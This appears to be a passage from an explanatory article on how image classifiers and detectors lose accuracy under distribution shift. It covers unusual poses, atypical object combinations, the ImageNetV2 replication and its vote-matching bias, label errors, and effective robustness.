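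The nail and shovel examples involve spurious cues. A training label applies to the whole image, so anything that often appears alongside the object helps the network predict the label. Snow makes a shovel more likely, and a test set from the same source contains the same pattern, so relying on snow does no harm there and may even raise the score. It causes errors when the shovel is in a garage, or when there is snow and no shovel.

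Training a model to ignore the surroundings altogether would be a mistake. Borji points out that people rely heavily on context, and that much of the success of convolutional networks comes from using it. It is more useful to measure how much accuracy a model loses when the context is misleading but the object is in plain view. This is hard to do with pictures from the web, because photographs with odd surroundings may also have odd lighting, poor focus or a badly placed object. Researchers have therefore built tests that change one thing at a time.

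### Odd poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used a 3D renderer to rotate familiar objects in every direction. They bought about 100 3D models of objects and kept the 30 best, each belonging to an ImageNet class found in traffic, such as a school bus or a traffic light. To check that the renderings were good enough, they tested them on Inception-v3, a Google classifier, which correctly labelled 83.23% of renderings in ordinary views, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet photographs.

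They then placed each object at random positions and angles against a plain grey background. Inception-v3 classified the median object correctly 3.09% of the time. Rotating an object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees around one axis could make a right answer wrong. Of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong, a ResNet-50 also got 99.4% wrong, and YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different dataset, got 75.5% wrong.

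The 3% figure measures the share of possible poses that a classifier handles, which can be tiny even if the classifier handles nearly every pose that drivers see. The random placements gave an upside-down bus the same chance as an upright one, and many put the object much farther from the camera than the check on ordinary views did. The correct answers came mostly from objects close to the camera, so some failures probably reflect the object's size in the image as much as its angle.

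Abbas and Deny (2022) ran a gentler test in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*. They took 17 objects that a ResNet-50 recognised more than 90% of the time when nearly upright, rotated them around one axis at a time, and tested 38 networks on the 27,540 resulting images. Accuracy fell by an average of 29.5 percentage points compared with upright objects. The losses ranged from 14.5 to 45.5 points, and all of the networks did worst when the object was at 90 degrees.

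The network with the smallest loss had trained on 300 million images, and networks with large training sets generally did better. But a model pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images did not beat the first network, perhaps because the first had also trained on rotated and slanted copies of its images. Even the first network mistook a tank at 90 degrees for a shield and a cannon for a harp.

Abbas and Deny also found that the weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright behind a tilted object, while the strongest did better when the background tilted too. Presumably the upright background helped the weaker networks, and the mismatch between object and background hurt the performance of the stronger ones.

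Their most useful result for the long tail is that combined changes lower accuracy more than single ones. When they rotated objects around all three axes and also resized them, the loss grew to between 24.5 and 78.2 points. For most networks, multiplying the accuracy on rotated objects by the accuracy on resized ones predicted the combined accuracy well. A network that is right on 80% of rotated objects and 70% of resized ones should be right on about 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of objects that are both. If real photographs behave the same way, five mild oddities that each leave accuracy at 90% would together bring it down to 59%. This is relevant to Koopman's argument about new combinations of ordinary things, because a model can do tolerably on each oddity alone and still fail on many combinations.

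So far, networks have lost less accuracy on real photographs than on renderings. Abbas and Deny took about 10,000 images from videos in which people walked around everyday objects, and compared them with photographs of the same classes in ImageNetV2, a later test set modelled on ImageNet. Accuracy was on average 5.2 points lower on the video images, and four networks with very large training sets lost almost none. People filming a chair rarely show it from below, so the videos contain fewer extreme views than the renderings. The results on renderings are more relevant to a self-driving car, which may come across an overturned lorry, than to a photo app, which will seldom be given a picture of an upside-down chair.

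*Objaverse* (2022) ran a similar test on a much larger collection of 3D objects, rendering each one from 12 random directions. Accuracy on a random view was far lower than accuracy on the best view of each object. This comparison slightly exaggerates the difference, since twelve attempts give a model more chances to be right by luck.

Multimodal language models were not much better at first. Ollikka, Abbas and Deny (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, found that people recognised objects in odd poses very well, while standard networks and most multimodal models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, did badly. Gemini 1.5, however, was highly robust. When people saw the pictures only briefly, their accuracy fell to the level of the networks, though they still behaved differently from them. Ollikka and colleagues took this drop as a sign that recognising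 an odd pose takes extra mental steps. The Gemini result also shows that the other models did not fail because of a limit on neural networks in general.

Renderings and edited photographs, such as a picture of a dog with an added fifth leg, are not natural images as Taori and colleagues use the term. Such a picture can reveal that a model relies on learned associations about dogs instead of counting the legs. But five-legged dogs are very rare, so a score on such pictures doesn't estimate how often the model will fail on photographs that people take.

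### Odd company

An object can also be upright, well lit and in full view but in unusual surroundings. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how much such surroundings affect modern models, using photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes in which annotators marked objects from 80 categories.

They began by measuring how strongly any two categories go together. If *p(i)* is the share of images containing category *i* and *p(i, j)* the share containing both *i* and *j*, the normalised pointwise mutual information is

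$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log\left[\,p(i,j)\,/\,p(i)\,p(j)\,\right]}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

The numerator compares how often the two categories appear together with how often they would by chance. The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1, so common and rare categories are comparable. Zero means the two appear together as often as they would by chance.

In an invented collection of 10,000 photographs, 100 contain toasters, 200 contain microwaves and 2,000 contain cars. By chance, a toaster and a microwave would appear together in 2 photographs. If they appear together in 10, the ratio is 5, and the NPMI is log 5 / −log 0.001 = 1.61 / 6.91, or about 0.23. A toaster and a car would appear together in 20 photographs by chance. If they appear together in only 5, the ratio is 0.25 and the NPMI is −1.39 / 7.60, or about −0.18.

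Gairola and colleagues treated each category as an anchor and ranked its partner categories by NPMI, labeling the top fifth typical and the bottom fifth atypical. A COCO validation photograph went into the typical group if it showed the anchor with at least one typical partner and no atypical one, and into the atypical group if the reverse was true. Typical photographs were far more common, so for each anchor the team kept only about as many of them as there were atypical ones. That left 465 typical and 389 atypical photographs. The gap is a model's score on the typical group minus its score on the atypical group.

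| Model | How it works | Score used | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, smaller version | Detector with a fixed list of classes | Average precision | 9.5 |
| Co-DINO, larger version | Detector with a fixed list of classes | Average precision | 5.4 |
| Grounding DINO | Detector that looks for written class names | Average precision | 6.3 |
| DINOv3 (base size) | Frozen network with a linear classifier | F1 | 8.6 |
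| CLIP | Contrastive image-text model | Average precision | 9.5 |
| OpenCLIP | Contrastive image-text model | Average precision | 11.0 |

F1 and average precision both combine precision and recall, but their scales differ, so the rows for different kinds of model are not strictly comparable. The fifth family was multimodal language models, represented by LLaVA-OneVision, which also did worse on the atypical photographs.

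The direction of this result is more certain than its size. The atypical group has only 389 photographs across 64 categories, and 28 of those categories have fewer than three photographs each. The gap also depends on the definition of "typical". For the smaller Co-DINO with standard training, it was 4.9 points when the groups used the top and bottom 10% of partners, 9.2 with 20%, and 3.9 with 30%. If unusual partners were the only cause, the most extreme split should give the largest gap, but the 20% split did. The gap remained at every cut-off. When Gairola and colleagues measured typicality with a different dataset, Objects365, the gaps they checked shrank by 0.5 to 3.9 points but did not disappear.

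STRANGE-Bench is a synthetic test set built to include object combinations missing from COCO's photographs, such as a toaster with a giraffe. Each of its 5,523 scenes shows an anchor object alone or with up to five others. A program chose the objects, a small language model usually planned the layout and wrote a caption, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large generated the image. Other vision models then marked the objects and rejected scenes with missing or unwanted ones, leaving 44.6% of the generated scenes.

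On these scenes, the objects around the anchor affect some models much more than others. As the number of partners rose from one to four, the gap for DINOv3 with a linear classifier kept growing and reached 37.2 points. For the smaller Co-DINO, it levelled off at about 8 points from two partners on. A DINOv3 network fine-tuned on COCO scored 92.0 when the anchor appeared alone in an unusual setting. With four other objects, it scored 88.6 if they were typical and 48.0 if they were atypical.

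Generated images can have defects that make an object unrecognizable even to people. To check for this, Gairola and colleagues asked volunteers to list everything they could identify in 200 scenes from an earlier version of the set. People named the anchor in 98.3% of scenes where it stood alone and in 97.3% of scenes that paired it with objects it never accompanies in COCO. On the same scenes, the fine-tuned DINOv3 fell from 98.0% to 67.0%. This is good evidence that image defects did not cause DINOv3's drop.

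### Whether scale removes the bias

Results from Gairola and colleagues suggest that more training data does not solve the problem, even though a larger and more varied set might include more unusual combinations of objects. A larger network may help a little. OpenCLIP trained on about 2 billion image-text pairs, five times as many as CLIP, with an image network of the same size. Its gap was larger on real photographs (11.0 points against 9.5) and on STRANGE-Bench (14.7 against 10.8). Three generations of DINO, trained on progressively more images, had gaps of 19.3, 21.5 and 23.9 points on STRANGE-Bench.

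With the training data held fixed, the gap shrank as networks got bigger, from 16.5 points for the smallest OpenCLIP model to 11.0 for the largest, and from 28.1 to 19.8 for DINOv3.

The three DINO generations differ in training methods as well as data size, so the rise in the gap may not come from the data at all. It isn't clear that more web photographs help, since they too show toasters in kitchens, but the experiment doesn't show that they hurt.

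### Pasting objects where they don't belong

If training images teach a network to associate toasters with microwaves, one remedy is to change the images. Copy-paste training cuts objects out of some images and pastes them into others. XPaste, one such method, uses both real and generated cut-outs and chooses them without regard to what is already in the image it pastes them into.

Gairola and colleagues changed how the pasted object is chosen. Their method, anchor-atypicality sampling, takes the largest object in a training picture as the anchor and gives each pairing of the anchor with another object a score *A* = (1 − NPMI)/2, or 1 if the two never appear together in COCO. It picks an object to paste with probability proportional to exp(3.5 × *A*). In the invented collection above, with a toaster as the anchor, the method would paste a car about twice as often as a microwave, and a giraffe,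 which never appears with a toaster, nearly nine times as often as a microwave. In the last part of training, they also added 7,805 generated scenes of atypical objects, and then averaged the resulting network with the one from ordinary copy-paste training.

The largest improvement was for DINOv3 fine-tuned on COCO:

| Training | Gap on COCO photographs | Average gap on STRANGE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
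| Standard | 5.5 | 22.2 |
| XPaste alone | 4.1 | −0.7 |
| XPaste with anchor-atypicality sampling | 3.9 | −0.8 |

The full method cut the gap by 1.6 points on real photographs and 23.0 on synthetic ones, and raised overall F1 on COCO slightly, from 81.9 to 82.5. XPaste alone accounts for 1.4 of the 1.6 points and 22.9 of the 23.0. The new sampling rule added the rest, and over repeated training runs its contribution on real photographs shrinks to about 0.1 points. The rule improved scores on atypical synthetic scenes more than it narrowed the gap. For Grounding DINO on real photographs, the gap was smaller with XPaste alone (5.6 points) than with both XPaste and the new rule (6.0).

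Removing accompanying objects worked less well than pasting. The team took training photographs with exactly two categories, painted one object out and kept only the other's label. The gap on STRANGE-Bench fell from 20.0 points to 18.2, but the gap on real photographs rose from 4.8 to 5.2. The team's explanation is that a network learns to handle the surroundings it sees in training and, unlike pasting, removing an object adds no new ones.

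The method works almost perfectly on generated scenes but only modestly on real ones. Part of the reason may be that the extra training scenes came from the same image generator as the test, although the method still helped the two detectors that Gairola and colleagues tested on 999 scenes from a smaller version of the generator. A likelier explanation is that real photographs of unusual combinations of objects are also difficult for reasons that pasting doesn't address, such as objects being small or half-hidden. The method has not been shown to help contrastive or multimodal models, which Gairola and colleagues left out because those models' biases come from web-scale pretraining. It also carried over poorly to the photographs in Objects365, where the gap for the fine-tuned DINOv3 was 7.9 points with standard training and 7.7 with the full method.

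## Why scores fall on a newly collected dataset

Accuracy also falls on datasets that nobody designed to be hard. Even when a team downloads ordinary photographs of the same objects and labels them carefully, a good model can make many more mistakes than expected from its test score. Part of this loss comes from the models and part from how people build datasets, and researchers have needed several rounds of work to separate the two.

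### Training on one dataset and testing on another

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained the same kind of classifier on each of six photo collections in which annotators had marked cars and people. For cars, they trained each classifier on 500 pictures with a car and 2,000 without, then tested it on 50 pictures with a car and 1,000 without from each of the six collections. The scores are average precision, where 100 is perfect, averaged over 20 runs.

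| Trained on | Tested on the same collection | Average over the other five |
|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 |
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | 35.2 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 |

Single rows can mislead because some test sets are easier than others. The PASCAL classifier's loss looks small because its own test pictures were hard and some of the others were easy. At finding people, it scored higher on the other collections (27.1) than on its own (20.7). The bottom row is a fairer comparison because every collection counts equally as a test set in both columns. In that row, the score roughly halves.

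Torralba and Efros suggested four causes for the drop in scores. Collectors prefer different kinds of scene, and photographers tend to take an object from the same few angles. Annotators use different words for the same thing, such as "grass" and "lawn". Finally, the pictures that don't contain a given object, such as a car, differ between collections. To test this last cause, they kept each collection's car pictures but drew the pictures without cars from all six collections. Detection scores fell by about 20% on three of them.

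The datasets differed enough for a simple program to recognise where a picture came from. Given cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, it named the right dataset 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, and ImageNet had a lot of racing cars.

Larger collections have not removed the problem. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeats the experiment on collections such as YFCC (Flickr photographs) and CC (captioned web images). These have no labels in common, so the comparison uses the loss on a self-supervised training task, where lower is better. On held-out YFCC images, a network trained on YFCC had a loss of 1.76 and one trained on CC had 1.97. On CC images, the YFCC network had 2.20 and the CC network had 1.76. In every case, the network trained on the same collection as the test images did best. This loss doesn't convert into accuracy,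 so the results show the direction of the effect but not how large it would be in practice.

Datasets collected for different purposes will probably differ. A stricter test is to repeat the original collection process as closely as possible and check whether models score as well on the new dataset.

### A second ImageNet, made by the same recipe

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets to match those of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. Almost all the images in ImageNet's validation set came from Flickr, so the researchers searched Flickr for the same class names, mostly among photographs from the year after the ImageNet team published its 2012 data. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" ranking might have relied on models trained on ImageNet.

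The ImageNetV2 team collected 208,145 candidate images. Mechanical Turk workers saw grids of 48 images and ticked those that showed a given class, as in the original ImageNet procedure. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. The team mixed images from the original validation set into the grids to measure how often the same workers ticked them. For each class, they then picked ten new images whose selection frequencies followed the same distribution as the originals. They removed near-duplicates and wrong images by hand, and the final set had 10,000 images. They ran no models on the images until the set was finished.

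They tested 67 models on ImageNetV2. All of them lost accuracy, mostly between 11 and 14 points.

| Model | Original validation set | ImageNetV2 | Loss in points | Rank on original → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 → 44 |
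| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |

The models' ranking hardly changed, and most of the swaps were between models with similar scores. On 2,000 new pictures from the same source as CIFAR-10, scores fell by 3 to 15 points. The best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and the ranking again stayed nearly the same.

### Chance, test-set reuse or different images

Write a hat over err for an error rate measured on a test set, with *P* for the original source and *Q* for the new one. The increase in measured error splits into three parts:

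$$\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_Q - \widehat{\mathrm{err}}_P = (\mathrm{err}_P - \widehat{\mathrm{err}}_P) + (\mathrm{err}_Q - \mathrm{err}_P) + (\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_Q - \mathrm{err}_Q)$$

The drop in score combines the effects of adaptive overfitting to the old test set, a real difference between the sources of the two datasets, and chance in the new sample. Chance is easy to rule out, because with 10,000 images it moves the score by about one point at most.

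The newest models lost slightly less than the old ones, and this trend held across the whole range of models. If overfitting were the main cause, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had been tuned the most. However, Recht and colleagues pointed out that if reusing the test set had inflated every model's score by the same amount, the ranking would not change, so this comparison would not detect it.

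Their cross-validation experiment partly fills this gap. They held out 50,000 ImageNet training images, replaced them with the official validation images, and retrained a ResNet-50. They did this five times with different held-out images. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct class is among the model's five best guesses, was between 92.55% and 92.62% on the held-out images, compared with 92.5% on the official validation set and 84.7% on ImageNetV2. ResNet-50 therefore scored about the same on images that had never served as a test set as on images that researchers had been using for years. The check isn't perfect, because developers also tune their models to fit the training images well.

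Other factors also explain little of the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10. About 8% of its original test images were near-copies of other images in the dataset, but these account for less than one percentage point of the drop. Retuning a network's training settings to suit the new images raised its accuracy on them only from 85.3% to 85.8%.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) note in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that other studies, including a replication of the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, also found little sign of overfitting from reusing test sets. One proposed reason is that the models make similar mistakes, so researchers have few chances to pick one that happens to suit a particular test set.

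The remaining explanation is a difference between the images. Recht and colleagues made two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates and showed how sensitive scores are to the choice of images.

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images (ImageNetV2) | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
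| The ten most often ticked in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs, yet accuracy varies by 14 points between them. This is about the same as the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks developed after AlexNet. Images that more people tick as matching their label are also easier for models to classify.

But this explanation does not fit the first row. Workers selected the original validation images 71% of the time and the matched ones 73% of the time, so the new set should have been slightly easier. Models scored almost 12 points lower on it.

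### How matching on noisy votes biases the result

Engstrom and colleagues traced most of this puzzle to how the images were matched by votes. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of how many people would tick an image, so a mediocre image can by luck get as many votes as a clear one. The new Flickr candidates included many mediocre images, while the ImageNet team had already removed most such images from the validation set. A candidate is therefore less clear, on average, than a validation image with the same votes.

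An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose every image is either clear, meaning 90% of people would tick it, or unclear, meaning 50% would. In the original set, 90% of the images are clear, compared with only 20% of the Flickr candidates. Ten workers vote on each image, and the team selects candidates so that the new set has the same distribution of vote counts as the original.

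Take the images with exactly eight ticks. A clear image gets eight ticks with probability 0.194 and an unclear one with probability 0.044. In the original set, the clear images with eight ticks make up 0.9 × 0.194 = 0.174 of the total and the unclear ones 0.1 × 0.044 = 0.004, so 98% of the eight-tick images are clear. Among the candidates, the products are 0.2 × 0.194 = 0.039 and 0.8 × 0.044 = 0.035, so only 52% are clear. Repeating this for every number of ticks, and assuming a model that gets 80% of clear images and 40% of unclear ones right, gives these totals:

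| | Original set | New set after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of ticks in the votes used for matching | 86% | 86% |
| Images that are really clear | 90% | 73% |
| Average share of ticks from a fresh group of workers | 86% | 79% |
| Model's accuracy | 76% | 69% |

The model loses 7 points even though it hasn't changed and handles each kind of image as it did before. Rechecking the same votes wouldn't reveal the mistake. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to sorting coins. A fair coin that lands heads ten times in a row looks the same as a two-headed coin until someone tosses it again.

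Using more voters per image reduces the bias but never fully removes it. In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues assumed that true selection frequencies follow a Beta(2, 2) distribution for Flickr candidates and a Beta(3, 2) distribution for ImageNet images. With *n* voters per image, the matched set behaves like a mixture in which a fraction *n*/(*n* + 4) of the images are as clear as ImageNet's and the rest are as clear as unfiltered Flickr images. The unfiltered share is 29% with ten voters and 9% with forty.

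To see whether this had happened to ImageNetV2, Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes from 40 workers per image, mixing old and new images in the grids. The original images averaged 85.2% and the ImageNetV2 images 80.7%, a deficit of 4.5 points for the new set, whereas Recht and colleagues had found a 2-point advantage (73% against 71%). Both new averages are higher than the earlier ones, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid more and accepted only workers with a good record. The bias also appears in the 2019 votes, since repeating the matching with five votes per image instead of ten widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points.

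They then asked what accuracy models would have on ImageNetV2 if its images were as clear as the original ones. If *s* is an image's true selection frequency and *p*₁(*s*) its distribution in the original validation set, that accuracy is

$$\int \Pr(\text{correct on ImageNetV2} \mid s)\; p_1(s)\, ds$$

In words, it takes the model's accuracy at each level of clarity and averages the results in the original set's proportions. The difficulty is that nobody can observe *s*, only votes. The team estimated the accuracy in three ways:

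1. They treated the 40 fresh votes as exact. The average gap fell from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty votes are still noisy, so this repeats the original mistake on a smaller scale and corrects too little.
2. They used the jackknife, a standard method that measures how the estimate shifts when one voter at a time is left out, and subtracts the bias this implies. The gap fell to 4.6 points.
3. They fitted smooth curves to the true frequencies, treating each image's votes as random draws. The gap fell to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5.

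The last figure depends on the shape of the fitted curves, although it changed little when the team made the curves more or less flexible. Some bias probably remains. A few workers tick more freely than others, which adds noise that the calculation leaves out. The original images also passed two screenings by different groups of people, years apart, while the new ones passed only one. Correcting for either problem would presumably shrink the gap further. The remaining gap may include some overfitting from reuse, which the correction does not separate from a real difference in the images.

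The reanalysis also removes one piece of evidence against overfitting. Before the correction, each point of accuracy gained on the old images corresponded to a gain of 1.13 points on the new ones. After the correction, the gain was 1.01 ± 0.09 points. Later models still don't appear to gain less on the new images, but they no longer clearly gain more.

### Wrong and missing labels

All of this assumes that the labels are right. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators relabel the whole ImageNet validation set, creating ReImageNet. The annotators could consult suggestions from several models. They drew a box around every object that a viewer would notice straight away and gave it every label that fit.

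| What the new labels show | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One valid label, and the original label agrees | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One valid label, and the original is wrong | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several valid labels, including the original | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several valid labels, but not the original | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No object from any of the 1,000 classes | 1,886 | 3.8% |

About 12% of the images have a wrong original label (the second, fourth and fifth rows combined). A third of the images have more than one valid label. One photograph labelled "barbershop" also shows a television and a wall clock, so the old labels count "wall clock" as a mistake. Some errors are hard to spot. The annotators traced a photograph of a snake labelled as a Saharan horned viper to a wildlife biologist in Utah and found that the snake was a sidewinder.

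The new labels help some models far more than others. On the images that have a valid class, the accuracy of the multimodal language model GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, while EVA-02, a strong classifier trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at 91.3% to 91.4%. EVA-02 seems to have learned some of ImageNet's errors. Its answers matched the original labels on about 43,940 of these images, but the original label is valid for at most about 42,570 of those. On the remaining images, at least 1,370, it gave a label that the annotators had rejected. These make up a third of all the images whose original label was rejected. The annotators may be wrong in some of these cases, but a model that reproduces its dataset's mistakes is marked correct for them on the original test set.

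The test sets that other teams derived from ImageNet also contain label errors. Volkov and colleagues estimated how many using two models that tend to make different mistakes, GPT-5.4 and the contrastive image-text model SigLIP 2. When both gave the same answer for an ImageNet image, that answer was wrong according to the new labels 4.74% of the time. On ImageNetV2 they agreed on 6,801 images, and their shared answer differed from the set's label on 11.15% of these. If the models are also jointly wrong on 4.74% of these images, the labels are wrong on the remaining 6.41%, or about 436 images. Using the same method, they found 433 suspect labels in ImageNet-A, 436 in the part of ObjectNet that shares ImageNet's classes, and 2,861 in ImageNet-Sketch, a set of about 51,000 drawings.

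Volkov and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because the figures exclude every image on which the two models disagree. I would be more cautious about ImageNetV2.

 

The new dataset's images are less clear than the originals, so the two models may well both be wrong more often on them. Each image also has only one label, so the models can agree on a valid answer that differs from it. On the other hand, the 3,199 images on which the models disagreed probably include wrong labels too.

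Label errors lower accuracy on both the old and the new set, so they would widen the gap only if the new set had an excess of them. The size of any such excess is unknown, because Volkov and colleagues relabelled only the original validation images. The labels of those images are still being revised. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) rechecked 2,597 validation images that ReImageNet's annotators had marked as uncertain or as showing none of the classes. They found that 962 (37%) do show one of the classes, and they could not settle on a label for another 980.

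### How much of today's gap is a failure to extrapolate

The gap has narrowed since 2019 but not closed. In Meta's 2025 comparison of large pretrained networks, each with a linear classifier trained on ImageNet, the best models lost 7 to 8 points on ImageNetV2.

| Model | Original validation set | ImageNetV2 | Loss in points | Errors on new set ÷ errors on old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large), tested in 2019 | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1.63 |
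| Perception Encoder | 89.3% | 81.6% | 7.7 | 1.72 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 81.6% | 7.5 | 1.69 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 7.0 | 1.60 |

The last column suggests that models have improved mostly by making fewer mistakes on both sets of images. They still make 60% to 70% more mistakes on ImageNetV2 than on the original images, as the best model of 2019 did.

Engstrom and colleagues estimate that about 8 of the original 11.7 points were lost because ImageNetV2 contains more unclear images. Models also do badly on the unclear images in the original set, so most of the loss is probably not a failure to extrapolate. It comes from a subpopulation shift, a change in the proportions of the kinds of images the original set already contains. That leaves about 30% of the gap unexplained. If the same share were unexplained for today's models, it would be a little over 2 points, and label errors, test-set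 reuse and leftover bias could all contribute to it. This figure is only a rough guide, because nobody has yet repeated the correction for these models.

The drop in accuracy matters to users whatever its cause. ImageNetV2 contains real photographs that most workers recognised, and a developer who relied on the validation score would have overestimated the models' accuracy by 7 to 12 points.

The bias that Engstrom and colleagues found doesn't directly explain the drop on CIFAR-10, because Recht and colleagues did not match its images on votes. They also gave nine graduate students the images that were hardest for models in each set, 500 old and 115 new. The students did about as well on both, averaging 0.8 points higher on the new images, while common networks lost about 8 points on the new set as a whole. This suggests a weakness in the models, though the study was small. The weakness isn't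 clearly a failure to extrapolate, because the new images are very similar to the old ones. The best network that the team trained to tell the two sets apart was right only 53.1% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%.

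## Comparing models by how well they extrapolate

A fairer way to compare how well models extrapolate is to check whether each one does better on the new dataset than its in-distribution accuracy predicts. Accuracy on the new dataset doesn't by itself show how well a model handles the shift, because a model that is better at everything scores higher there too. On the ImageNetV2 photographs, PNASNet beat AlexNet by 28 points, but it was already 26 points ahead on the original validation set.

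### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues turned this question into a measurement. They took standard models, meaning ones without any special robustness training, and plotted each model's shifted accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. A line fitted through these points gives a baseline β(*x*), the shifted accuracy to expect from a model with in-distribution accuracy *x*. The effective robustness of a model *f* is its height above that baseline:

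$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{in}}(f))$$

They fitted the line on the logit scale, where logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)) is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The logit has no upper limit, whereas accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line through ordinary percentages eventually becomes inaccurate.

Suppose the baseline for some shift is logit(shifted) = logit(in-distribution) − 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 from the logit multiplies the odds by about 0.55. Model A labels 80% of the in-distribution images correctly, which is odds of 4 to 1. The baseline therefore predicts odds of about 2.2 to 1 on the shifted images, or 68.7% accuracy.

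| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Predicted shifted accuracy | Observed shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 68.7% | 73% | 4.3 points |
| B | 88% | 80.1% | 80% | none |

Model B is more accurate on the new images, so it is the better choice for use on them. Model A is more interesting for research because something besides its ordinary accuracy helps it handle the shift.

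The size of the drop is also a poor measure, because it varies with in-distribution accuracy even when effective robustness does not. On this baseline, a model with 60% in-distribution accuracy falls to 45.2%, a loss of 14.8 points, while a model with 95% falls to 91.2%, a loss of 3.8 points. Neither has any effective robustness. Dividing shifted accuracy by in-distribution accuracy has the same problem. The ratio is 0.75 for the first model, 0.96 for the second, and 0.91 for Model A. Some papers from 2026 call this kind of ratio "effective robustness", so their figures are not comparable with those of Taori and colleagues.

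Training can increase a model's effective robustness while making it less accurate on the shifted images. Suppose Model A is Model B after robustness training that raised effective robustness by 4.3 points but lowered accuracy on the shifted images by 7 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the treated model's accuracy on the shifted images minus the untreated model's, which here is −7 points. They count a treatment as useful only if both effective and relative robustness are positive.

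The 0.6 in this example is invented, but it is close to the drop on ImageNetV2. The five 2019 models in the earlier table lose 0.50 to 0.62 on the logit scale, and the three large pretrained 2025 models lose 0.55 to 0.63.

### What 204 models showed

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, collecting about a billion predictions. The models included 78 standard ones, from AlexNet to EfficientNet, 86 meant to be more robust through methods such as adversarial training or special data augmentation, and 30 that were trained on far more data than ImageNet contains. Most of the conditions were synthetic, including 38 kinds of image corruption. The natural shifts included ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and sets of video frames. Where a test set covered only some of ImageNet's classes, Taori and colleagues measured in-distribution accuracy on the same classes.

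The baseline, fitted only to the standard models, explained nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and most of it on ObjectNet (0.95). The r² was 0.83 on one of the video datasets, whose categories match ImageNet's poorly.

Most robustness treatments left models on the line for these natural shifts. The main exceptions among accurate models were trained on much more data, and their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was small. It was 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes and 1.5 points for several pretrained on a billion Instagram images. Extra data did not always help, and one network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. On video frames, adversarially trained models had positive effective robustness but, on average, negative relative robustness.

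Robustness to synthetic shifts was a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness on corrupted images had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Averaging over many corruptions may hide a few that are better predictors, and brightness changes and blur did predict robustness to natural shifts better than most. But models trained on those two corruptions gained no substantial effective robustness on new datasets.

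The baseline for predicting ImageNet-A accuracy from ImageNet accuracy has to bend at about ResNet-50's accuracy. It bends there because Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the photographs with ResNet-50. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while for more accurate models, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. A straight baseline would have made every later model look remarkably robust.

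### How widely the line holds

A straight trend on copies of ImageNet might appear only on copies. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) checked this by training more than 3,000 models on several tasks and testing each on data from the same source as its training data and on data from a different source. The models included neural networks and older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests. The paper replaced the logit with the very similar probit scale, which converts an accuracy into the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

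| Training data | New test data | Fit of the line (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a replication | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same classes with images from ImageNet | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with simulated fog | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| YCB-Objects, rendered household objects | Same objects, altered light and texture | 0.975 |
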